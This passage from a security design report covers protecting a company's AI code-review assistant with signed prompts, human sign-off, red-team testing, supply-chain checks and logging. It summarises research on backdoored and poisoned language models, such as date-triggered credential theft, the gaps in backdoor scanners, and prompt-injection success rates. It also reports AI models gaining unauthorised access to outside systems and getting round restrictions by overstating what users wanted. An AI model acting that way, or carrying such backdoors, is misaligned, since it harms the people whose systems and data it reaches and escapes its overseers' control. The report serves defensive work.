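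The program gives the model only the answer, not the network settings, because the settings would be valuable to a thief. The settings can be wrong or out of date, so for payment systems Larkmoor also tries to reach the interface from outside.

Some checks don't need a model at all. For any interface i, Larkmoor's software applies this rule:

moves_money(i) ∧ ¬verified_check(i) ⇒ finding(i)

An interface that moves money gets a finding unless someone has verified its permission check. Calling the interface internal has no effect, because the rule doesn't consider whether an interface is internal. The security team keeps the register of interfaces that move money, so a design document can't change which interfaces the rule covers.

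CodeRabbit's one consistent success shows the appeal of such rules. On every attempt, it flagged a function that runs text as code, whatever the explanation said. But a rule finds only the kinds of weakness that someone anticipated, and Larkmoor still needs the model to find flaws that arise from how several systems interact.

### Signed system prompts

A single change to the system prompt could undo these protections, for example by telling the assistant to accept documents' claims about their interfaces. Lilli's prompts were in a database that an outsider could have changed through a flaw in the web application. Larkmoor keeps its system prompt, security rules and list of tools in version control, which records every change and who made it.

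A change takes effect in four steps:

1. A member of the security team proposes the new version.
2. A second member reads the differences and approves them.
3. A separate server checks both approvals, computes a fingerprint of the files and signs it with a key that the assistant's machines don't hold.
4. Before each review, the assistant's software computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature. If they don't match, it doesn't start the review.

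Someone who changes the stored prompt can't produce a valid signature, and an intruder with one reviewer's account can't approve their own change. The software also rejects old versions, since an attacker might otherwise restore a weaker prompt whose signature is still valid. Each finding includes the prompt version that produced it, so if a bad change gets through, Larkmoor can find and rerun the affected reviews.

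The signature proves who approved the prompt but doesn't guarantee that the prompt is good. It also doesn't cover the model, which could contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Emergency changes take longer because they need two people, but this should rarely be a problem with eight people on the security team.

### Human sign-off for serious findings

Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES can stop the assistant from closing a finding after it reads untrusted text, but an engineer who believes a false claim in that text can still close the finding by hand. At Larkmoor, only a member of the security team can close or downgrade a serious finding. The reviewer sees the original finding, the reason for closing it and the evidence, rather than a summary by the assistant. If the refund team's reason is that the interface is internal, the reviewer sees who wrote the claim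 and which document contradicts it.

If the team says it has fixed the flaw, the reviewer asks for a test that repeats the original attack. For the refund service, the test sends a large refund request from a clerk's account directly to the program, bypassing the web form. A fix that only made the form's check stricter would fail this test.

A new finding can also be lost if the model on Larkmoor's own machines, which compares each draft with the tracker, wrongly marks it as a duplicate. A reviewer therefore confirms the match whenever the model marks a serious draft as a duplicate.

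Sign-off shouldn't take long if Larkmoor limits it to serious findings. Suppose the teams close three a week and the model marks another three as duplicates. At 10 minutes each, they would take an hour a week across the whole team. Requiring sign-off for all 400 findings would take much longer and encourage reviewers to approve without reading.

Requiring sign-off to close a finding doesn't help with a weakness the assistant never reported. So for systems that handle payments, a reviewer also signs off on the whole review after reading the list of still-unverified claims. Alexopoulos and colleagues expect human reviewers to find their explanations suspicious, though they didn't test the explanations on people. A single plausible sentence about an internal interface would probably raise less suspicion, so the reviewer needs to see the evidence next to the claim.

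## Protecting the model, its training data and its software

Signing the system prompt achieves little if someone has tampered with the model or the software around it. Larkmoor should get both only from approved sources, check that nobody has changed them, and test every update before using it. It should also keep its design documents out of the model's training data, because a model can repeat what it learned to anyone who questions it. No current test reliably finds a backdoor, so the limits on the assistant's tools must work even if the model is malicious.

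### Fine-tuning or retrieval

Larkmoor's assistant finds design documents by retrieval. Larkmoor could instead fine-tune its downloadable model on all 3,000 of them. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, to make it more likely to produce text like the training examples. The model might learn the company's vocabulary and usual architecture, and each review would need less text in the context.

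The drawback is memorisation, in which a model learns passages closely enough to reproduce them. *LLM in the Middle* warns that a model may reveal access keys and proprietary data from its fine-tuning. Weights also have no equivalent of the permission lists attached to passages in the search index. The refund design would be spread over billions of numbers that also encode everything else the model has learned, so software couldn't hide it from one engineer and show it to another. Larkmoor has far too many overlapping projects to train a separate model for each group of readers.

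Deletion is difficult for the same reason. To remove a document reliably from the weights, Larkmoor would have to repeat the fine-tuning from the original model without that document. Quicker methods adjust the weights to suppress the text, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.

### Leakage of confidential chip designs

In *VeriLeaky*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of leakage with real confidential designs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, a small downloadable model, on public examples and 703 of their own chip modules, written in a language for describing circuits. They then asked the model for each module, using the description from training, so the test assumes an attacker who knows that wording.

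At the settings that produced the best code, about 38% of the generated modules were close enough in structure to the originals to count as leaks. A second measure compared what the circuits do, regardless of how they are written. The match with the originals averaged 32% across 27 combinations of settings and reached 46.5% in the worst case.

Some of this similarity probably isn't memorisation. In a separate test of code quality, a model that had never seen the confidential modules matched at least 80% of a module's function on about 11% of first attempts, compared with 16% for the best model trained on them. Much of a chip follows common practice, as does much of a payments system, so an outsider could guess that the refund service has a web form and a database, but not that it lacks a manager check. Fine-tuning on confidential designs also seems to have brought only a modest benefit, five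 percentage points on first attempts, though the benefit was larger over ten attempts.

Wang and colleagues tried to protect the designs with logic locking, which alters a circuit so that it works correctly only with a secret key. Training on locked designs reduced the functional match by almost 10 percentage points on average and by 13.8 at most. It also cut the best model's code quality by 10.8 points on average, roughly as much as the confidential designs had added. A design document can't be locked this way, and replacing its names wouldn't hide its flaws.

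### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Suppose Larkmoor could train a model on a dataset D that includes the refund design, and again on D′, which is the same except that it leaves the refund design out. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

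The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. δ is a small allowance for cases where the main bound fails, and ε (epsilon) sets how much the two probabilities may differ. Ignoring δ, at ε = 0.1 any result is at most about 1.1 times as likely with the refund design as without it, so the model reveals almost nothing about that document. The limit rises to about 55 times at ε = 4 and 3,000 times at ε = 8.

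The usual method caps each example's effect on every training step and adds random noise. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, applied it to a Llama model that they fine-tuned on 5,000 maths problems, then tried to extract the problems:

| Training | Correct answers on a maths test | Overlap of extracted text with real training problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
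| Ordinary | 14.0% | 50.9% |
| ε = 100 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| ε = 8 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| ε = 4 | 1.2% | 0.9% |

At ε = 100 the formal guarantee is worthless, since e¹⁰⁰ has 44 digits, yet the leak almost disappeared. The noise evidently stopped this attack far better than the guarantee implies, though a different attack might recover more. Even at this setting, the model lost two-thirds of its accuracy, and training needed about 1.5 times the memory and time. The model was weak at maths to begin with, so a stronger one might lose less accuracy.

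Differential privacy's guarantee covers one training example at a time, which is a problem for design documents because several may repeat the same fact. If ten documents mention that only the web form checks for a manager, the bound for that fact weakens from e^ε to e^(10ε). At ε = 0.1 the weaker bound is still only about 2.7, but at ε = 4 it is about 2 × 10^17.

### A base model built to steal training data

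The extraction in that test relied on a tampered base model, the model that a company downloads before fine-tuning it. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a model to answer a secret instruction by repeating requests from its training data, then publishes the model.
2. A company fine-tunes it on private examples, each made up of a request and an answer.
3. The attacker gives the secret instruction to the finished model, which now repeats the company's requests.

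The attacker only needs to question the finished model, and doesn't need to see the company's data or weights. Zhang and colleagues tested four base models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. At best, they recovered 76.3% of 5,000 private requests word for word with no prior knowledge of the data, and 94.9% in ideal conditions, where they knew how the requests began. The tampering didn't lower the models' scores on general tests.

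A company can look for a backdoor by asking the model to recite its training data. This partly worked when the secret instruction was an ordinary sentence, but not when the attacker used a nonsense phrase. Fine-tuning for longer made the extraction more accurate.

The attack depends on training software that teaches the model to predict the requests as well as the answers, which several popular tools do by default. If the requests contained the design documents and the answers contained the findings, Larkmoor could turn this off to stop the model from learning to recite the documents, but the model would still learn the findings, which are more valuable to a thief.

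Outsiders can't question Larkmoor's assistant directly, but an attacker could put the secret instruction in a ticket. The stolen text would then appear in a summary or a finding, and it would stay inside the company because the outward routes are closed.

Larkmoor therefore keeps using retrieval and doesn't fine-tune on its design documents or findings. If the downloadable model formats findings badly, Larkmoor can fine-tune it on invented systems and published threat models, since neither would reveal anything confidential if the model repeated it. This fixes the format but doesn't teach the model anything about Larkmoor's systems.

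### How few documents it takes to plant a backdoor

An attacker who doesn't publish models can still try to plant a backdoor by poisoning training data, for example with web pages that a developer later collects. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

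With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were too few. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. In fine-tuning, where the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data.

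A security reviewer would soon notice gibberish. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviour or for models above 13 billion parameters, and the best downloadable models are far larger than that. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The attacker must also get the documents into the training data, which may be harder than writing 250 of them.

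Someone who publishes a model has none of these difficulties. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to work normally until the date in their context reached a chosen year. From then on, the agents also sent the user's credentials to an outside address on at least 99.6% of requests, without mentioning it in their replies. The tampered versions did about as well on 18 standard benchmarks as a version given the same fine-tuning without the poison. In 161 training runs on one of the models, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced the backdoor, so 250 is probably too few for some behaviours.

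A backdoor in a review assistant could be harder to detect, because the assistant can do harm by leaving out findings. A certain phrase in a design document might make it omit every finding about permission checks. A date could also trigger a backdoor in the planning model, which might then close a finding before reading any untrusted text. Larkmoor's label rules would allow that, so the protection for serious findings is the rule that a person must approve closing them.

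### Scanning for backdoors

A Microsoft scanner looks for backdoors using only the model's files, without knowing the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well. The scanner therefore starts by getting the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and collecting the strings that recur. It then tests which strings change how the model processes a prompt, for instance by making the output unusually predictable. Finally, it compares the model's answers with and without the ten most suspicious strings.

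The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and five of six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Its last step requires a measure of bad behaviour, such as the number of flaws in the code. To find a backdoor that hides findings, Larkmoor would have to write its own measure, perhaps the number of findings per design. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that the scanner may miss triggers that vary with the context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

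The scanner can also fail at its first step, which is finding the trigger in the model's output. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that worked every time, although its trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of output.

Other methods have different gaps. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how an update had changed another model's weights. It flagged only 2 of 16 harmful updates of kinds the summary wasn't designed for. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a check on each input to models with adapters, the small sets of extra weights that some fine-tuning produces. The check rejected 98.5% of inputs containing a trigger and passed 96.6% of clean ones. At that rate, it would wrongly reject about four of the 120 documents in a refund review. It also doesn't apply to a base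 model without an adapter.

Pallakonda and colleagues had more success checking what the agent did. Their monitor inspected every tool call before it ran and caught all the malicious ones, while wrongly flagging 1.73% of legitimate calls. But the malicious calls were all the same, so the test provides little evidence about other attacks. Larkmoor's software already checks every tool call against fixed rules. These checks can't catch a finding the model leaves out, because the omission produces no tool call to inspect. This is another reason to have two models from different developers review important designs. The models are unlikely to share a backdoor unless both developers trained on the same poisoned pages.

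### Stolen or replaced weights

Larkmoor runs a public model unchanged, so a thief who copies its weights gets a file that anyone can download. Weights fine-tuned on the design documents would be much more valuable, because the thief could query the model about the documents for months on another computer, without access rules or logs.

Replacement is the greater danger for Larkmoor. An intruder who can write to the model's folder could swap in a backdoored version that gives normal answers to nearly every question. The model on Larkmoor's own machines reads all 400 findings and plans the assistant's actions, so a backdoor would give the intruder influence over both. Larkmoor makes the folder read-only for the assistant's account and compares the files' hash with an approved value stored on a separate server. Hashing a 500-gigabyte model can take several minutes, so the software runs this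 check each time the model starts rather than before every review. Larkmoor can't inspect the hosted model's weights and has to rely on the provider to check them.

### Model files that run code

Microsoft distinguishes a model's weights from the code that runs them, and points out that a model file can contain malware that runs when someone loads it. Some older formats allow code to run on loading by design. Safer formats, such as safetensors, store only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged.

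A safe weight format doesn't protect a user who also runs code from the same download. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that appeared in November on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If the user let the loading software run the publisher's code, that code stole credentials before the software had read any weights. Hours later the same account published another malicious model, and the site showed no warning for it. Hugging Face removed everything the same day. The security company JFrog found the models and saw no sign of a real victim.

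Some formats also include a chat template, a small script that arranges the system prompt, the question and the documents before the model reads them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that a scan of 3.27 million public model repositories found five models with malicious templates, downloaded 2,428 times in total. Some of the templates contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a program. Larkmoor's assistant can't run programs, but a malicious template could add an instruction to ignore permission checks. This would bypass the signature on the system prompt, so Larkmoor writes its own template and signs it along with the prompt.

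Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, reports that an AI agent breached the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. An intruder who could replace a file on such a site might also replace the hash next to it, so Larkmoor should get the expected hash from the model developer's own site where possible.

### The LiteLLM compromise

The assistant also depends on ordinary software libraries. LiteLLM, a popular one, passes requests to models from many providers, so it can handle every passage a company sends to those models and the access keys for each provider. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026.

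The first attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run automatically when they build their software. According to Akamai, the attackers exploited a misconfigured build process at Trivy to steal an access token. On 19 March they used the token to add malicious code to 76 of the 77 published versions of Trivy's build tool. The compromised tool then exposed credentials from projects that ran it, including LiteLLM's token for publishing on PyPI, the main public store of Python libraries.

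On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the malware ran on installation and sent credentials and files to an outside server. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* lists cloud credentials and database passwords among the targets. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* reports that PyPI blocked the package after about three hours and that it is normally downloaded about 3.4 million times a day. At an even rate, three hours would bring about 425,000 downloads, but anyone who had set their software to install an older version would have received that version instead.

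Datadog Security Labs stresses that these were the real packages, not imitations with similar names. Because the attackers had the project's own publishing credentials, checking that a release came from the right account wouldn't have helped. Datadog advises companies to assume that every credential on an affected machine has leaked, and to look for both the package and signs of further intrusion.

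The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the second attack, in October, to a leaked master key that nobody had revoked. Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them. An approval step is of little use if the same intruder can submit a package and approve it.

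### Installing and updating the assistant

Larkmoor uses the same procedure for models and libraries:

1. The security team keeps a short list of approved developers and download sites. Engineers can't install a model from anywhere else.
2. A download server, which holds no design documents or production credentials, fetches the files. It checks the developer's signature, if there is one, and the published hash.
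3. The server accepts only weight formats that can't run code, and removes any scripts and templates from the download.
4. The team first loads the model, or installs the library, on an isolated machine with no internet connection. If the software tries to connect to anything, the team investigates.
5. For libraries, Larkmoor pins the exact version and hash of each one, including those that other libraries bring with them. All its machines install from an internal copy.
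6. The assistant reviews a fixed set of old designs with known flaws. The team compares the results with those of the current version.
7. Two people approve the update from separate accounts. Larkmoor keeps the previous model, template and libraries together as one set, so that it can restore them if something goes wrong.

Pinning keeps a new malicious release out until someone chooses to update. To avoid installing one then, Larkmoor waits until a library release is a week old. That would have been long enough in March, when the malicious versions were available for three hours, but it won't catch malware that stays hidden for more than a week. Waiting also delays fixes for known flaws, so if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the team reads the code changes and installs the fix without waiting the week. It should examine the published package as well as the source code, because the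 two can differ.

The tests in step 6 are good at showing that an update has made the assistant worse, but they probably won't reveal a backdoor, since the team doesn't know the trigger. Restoring the previous version removes a bad library but doesn't recover stolen credentials, so Larkmoor also replaces every key that the affected machines held.

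## Testing the protections and detecting a breach

Larkmoor should attack its own assistant before anyone relies on it, and again after each change to the model, prompt or software. These tests can find mistakes, but even if every test attack fails, a later attack could succeed. Larkmoor therefore also has to record what the assistant does and plan its response to a leak. The records cost little to keep, but a thief could steal them too.

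### Outcomes to rule out

A test based on a list of known attacks misses any attack that isn't on the list. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, start instead from the outcomes to prevent, such as a hospital assistant leaking patient records, and work backwards through everything that must go wrong first. Quite different attacks often pass through the same few points, so one defence there can block several.

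Larkmoor rules out four outcomes:

- Text from a design document or finding reaches someone who isn't allowed to read it.
- The assistant omits, downgrades or closes a finding because of untrusted text.
- The assistant recommends a fix that leaves the flaw in place.
- The assistant runs with a prompt, model or tool that two people haven't approved.

An outside attacker who uses a malicious ticket or a tampered library to steal design documents needs a connection out of the assistant's machines. The firewall controls those connections, so it deserves more testing than any single filter.

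Larkmoor should use more than one method to look for paths to these outcomes. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. Each method revealed different threats, and all gave limited help with software supply chains and human behaviour. That is only one system, but it resembles an assistant that reads tickets. The short checklist in Shostack's *PHANTOM-B* (2026) includes one of the human problems, over-reliance, in which people accept a model's output because checking it takes effort.

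### The test procedure

1. Build a copy of the assistant with the same models, software and rules, but with invented design documents and findings.
2. Put a different harmless marker, such as a random 12-letter word, in each document and finding, so that testers can trace a copy to its source.
3. Place test instructions in every source of untrusted text: tickets, suppliers' attachments, engineers' documents, tracker comments and the nightly copies of manuals. Each instruction asks for something harmless that the rules forbid, such as closing an invented finding.
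4. Add false claims, without any instruction, to designs with known flaws.
5. Let the testers see the results, change their attacks and try again.
6. Review the same designs with no attack.

Before the first attack on the copy, someone should try to reach the internet from inside it rather than rely on the documentation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The network block on Copilot's sandbox also failed in ReLeak.

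The testers search for the markers in answers, tracker entries, notifications and requests to the provider. The test fails if a marker from a high-level document appears in a request to the provider, even if no attacker sees it. Searching for markers finds only copied text, and a model can paraphrase, so the invented documents should also contain odd facts, such as a refund limit of 437 euros, that a tester can recognise in any wording.

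Step 5 matters because defences that stop nearly all fixed attacks, such as the ones in AgentDojo, can fail against attackers who adapt. The testers should know how the assistant works, as a former employee would.

Larkmoor can test its fixed rules without a successful prompt injection. The team replaces the model with a small program that always requests the forbidden action, then checks that the software refuses. This takes hours rather than weeks, and the result doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists injection.

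The team reports three results separately:

| Result | What the team counts | What can distort it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaks | Attempts that put a marker or invented fact in front of a forbidden reader | Paraphrases that the search misses |
| Altered findings | Known flaws that the assistant reports normally, but omits, downgrades or fixes badly under attack | Ordinary variation between runs |
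| Lost usefulness | Extra flaws missed, reviews stopped and approvals requested when the protections are on and nobody is attacking | Test designs that are too easy |

A combined score would hide too much, since an assistant that refuses every request leaks nothing but is useless for review. Variation between runs is a problem mainly for the second result. If the assistant reports the missing manager check in 9 of 10 normal runs and 7 of 10 under attack, the difference could easily be chance, but 90 and 70 out of 100 would almost certainly not be.

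### Why a low success rate can mislead

Suppose 0.5% of the test attacks succeed. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help to predict the next, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.005 and n = 200, this is about 63%. Any customer could write 200 tickets.

Attempts are often not independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If one of ten kinds of review fails 5% of the time and the other nine never fail, the average failure rate is still 0.5%. An attacker who makes all 200 attempts against one randomly chosen kind has only about a 10% chance of success, but one who spreads them evenly over all ten has a 64% chance. An attacker who knows which kind is weak is almost certain to succeed.

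Published results show the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that model, and VentureBeat gives figures for its successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests, has newer figures.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Several, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
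| Opus 4.5, mixed tasks | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 5, mixed tasks | 0.4% | 4.8% in 15 | 5.8% |

*Attack success rate; the last column applies the formula to the first*

In another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 failed in five of 2,800 attempts, all within one of 14 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of failing, five failures would have been spread across about four scenarios.

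The formula can also be too optimistic, because an attacker who learns from each failure improves with every attempt, and a wording that works once may work in every later review that retrieves it.

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Zero successes in 200 attempts are therefore compatible with a rate of 1.5%. At that rate, another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, Larkmoor would need about 3,000 attempts without a success, which is practical only for automated attacks.

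### Results in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 vary enormously with the task and the attacker:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| The same | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
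| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

*Attack success rate. The benchmark rows give the chance of at least one success; the others give the share of all attempts that succeeded, then the scenarios with at least one success.*

The safeguards are probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browsing test, a second filter also blocked dangerous tool calls. The browsing attacks were fixed texts that testers had developed against an older model, so the zero result is weaker evidence than it looks. By contrast, Gray Swan, the company that built the coding attackers, trained the stronger one on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked. Anthropic considers that this gives the attacker more advantages than a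 real attack would, since an outsider usually doesn't know the target so well and risks detection with each attempt.

When a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. Security findings could easily trigger the same filter, so Larkmoor might choose a model for its resistance to attacks and often get answers from a weaker one. Larkmoor should test with documents like its own and check which model answered.

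The Gray Swan benchmark allows some comparison between developers. Its attacks come from public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions in a study co-written by staff from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and US government AI institutes. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and 24–53% of the time against most of the others. Gray Swan probably tested those models through their public services, with or without extra safeguards.

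The other developers disclose less in their own documents. In VentureBeat's comparison, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reported one test, which used known attacks on connections to other software and gave a single score. Google had published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini 3 models. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the common tests, and described an automated attacker the company had trained to find new weaknesses.

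These figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, shows that model matching or beating Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November. Even current figures would leave out much of what Larkmoor needs to know, because the Gray Swan benchmark counts harmful actions such as stealing or destroying data. An assistant could pass it and still accept a false claim that an interface is internal.

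### What to record

After a suspected leak, the security team has to work out what the assistant opened, what it did and where the text went.

| Record | Use after an incident |
| --- | --- |
| The person who asked, and the scope of the review | Helps to identify a stolen account |
| Each document and passage retrieved, with its version | Gives a list of exposed text |
| Each tool call, including blocked ones | Shows what the assistant did or tried to do |
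| Each outside destination, with the size of the request | Shows where text could have gone |
| Versions of the prompt, model, template and libraries | Identifies reviews that used a tampered version |

The surrounding software has to write these records because the model's own account isn't reliable evidence. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 got around restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user wanted, in under 0.01% of the internal uses the company monitored.

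A complete record of every context would contain much of the document store and many of the findings, so anyone who stole it wouldn't need to steal either separately. Lilli's 46.5 million stored chat messages show how much can build up. Larkmoor therefore keeps document numbers and versions in its main log instead of the text, which it can look up later. It keeps the full questions and replies for 90 days in an encrypted store with the same access rules as the high-level documents. The assistant's software can add to the log but can't read, change or delete it.

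Deleting the text after ninety days is a compromise, since investigators may want it later. Larkmoor keeps the main log for two years because intruders can wait for logs to expire, as those at F5 may have done.

Larkmoor also needs a list of all the places where it stores logs. When Anthropic looked for incidents like the four break-ins, its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. That search had missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A second search covered about 481 million. It scanned for simple signs such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Larkmoor can search in the same order, but an attacker's words can get into the logs through tickets, so a model that reads the logs is reading untrusted text.

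### Decoys and unusual searches

A decoy is an invented document that nobody has a reason to use. Larkmoor could write a design for a nonexistent payment system and set an alarm to go off when anyone opens it. But if the system searches documents by meaning, an innocent question about payments could retrieve the decoy and set off the alarm.

Larkmoor avoids this by indexing one decoy that no user may read. The permission filter should remove it, so if it appears in the model's context, the filter has failed. A second decoy is kept out of the index and contains an access key that grants no access but triggers an alarm when used. This catches a thief who copies the document store and tries the keys, but not one who only reads the designs. A fake weakness listed in the tracker could work similarly, but an engineer might waste a day trying to fix it.

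Unusually large retrievals are harder to interpret. Suppose engineers run 100 checks of their own designs each working day, and an alarm for large retrievals wrongly goes off for 1% of them. That produces about 250 false alarms a year, while a real theft might happen once in several years. The team would probably stop investigating the alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also miss smaller thefts.

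An intruder can stay below any such threshold by working slowly. With a reviewer's account, they could review one project of 120 documents a day and cover all 3,000 documents in 25 days if the projects didn't overlap. Each review would look normal. A better alarm compares reviews with the projects waiting for one, because the intruder's reviews would have no matching request. Reviewers would have to register any review they start out of curiosity, which takes a minute.

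### After a suspected leak

Suppose someone tries the decoy access key on a Tuesday morning. The team doesn't yet know whether the thief used the assistant, a stolen account or a backup, but it can start on the same steps:

1. **Cut outbound access.** The team blocks the assistant's connection to the provider, ends all sessions and stops scheduled reviews. It leaves the machines running, because their memory may contain evidence.
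2. **Preserve records.** It copies the logs, index, prompts, model files and tracker history to separate storage, and suspends the 90-day deletion.
3. **List the exposed documents.** It makes separate lists of what the intruder could have reached, what they opened and what left the company.
4. **Replace credentials.** From a clean machine, it replaces the assistant's keys, the reviewers' passwords and any working secrets in the exposed documents.
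5. **Hasten fixes.** It moves exposed weaknesses to the front of the queue, starting with severe ones in systems that outsiders can reach.
6. **Repeat reviews.** It reruns every review since the last version or date it can trust, and checks any finding that someone closed in that period.

Larkmoor should cut access immediately, even though this stops reviews and an intruder who notices may start deleting evidence. Some investigators prefer to watch an intruder for a while, but a single web address can carry several findings.

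If the provider keeps no logs, as with a no-retention service, it can offer little help with the second step, so Larkmoor's own records become more important. If those records are missing or the thief could have changed them, the team should treat everything the thief could have reached as exposed.

In the fourth step, the team has to replace even the credentials it believes nobody uses, because Cloudflare overlooked some of these and an intruder used them to get in. The team also has to close the route an attacker used before it replaces any credentials, or the attacker may collect the new ones.

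Larkmoor can't repair 400 weaknesses in a week, but it can make some of them harder to exploit. If the refund service has launched, the team can set the link to the bank to reject every refund above 500 euros until the program checks for a manager. Shops will complain about the delay to large refunds. Some of Mozilla's repairs took months, which is a reason to accept those complaints.

The last step, rechecking past reviews, matters even if no document has leaked. At 10 reviews a day, the assistant would have 300 to rerun for a thirty-day period. It can do this fairly quickly with a trusted prompt and model, and the reviewers then look only at findings that differ. They should first remove the text that caused the problem, or the new reviews may go wrong in the same way.

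If the leak includes customers' personal details from tickets, European data protection law generally gives Larkmoor 72 hours from discovery to notify the regulator.

### What official guidance requires

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes the best-known AI security guidance, a Top 10 of risks for applications built on language models. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the list begins with prompt injection, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information. It is useful for checking a test plan, but it isn't legally binding. Shostack finds it easy to learn but repetitive, since it lists leaks of sensitive information and leaks of system prompts separately.

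The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is also voluntary. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its allied counterparts publish recommendations on deploying AI securely, but private companies don't have to follow them. One of those counterparts, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has warned about prompt injection, but this is also only advice.

Larkmoor's binding duties come mainly from data protection law, financial regulation and its contracts with banks and card companies. A contract can also make voluntary guidance binding, for example if Larkmoor's bank requires it to follow the NIST framework. The test results and review records would then be evidence that Larkmoor did so.
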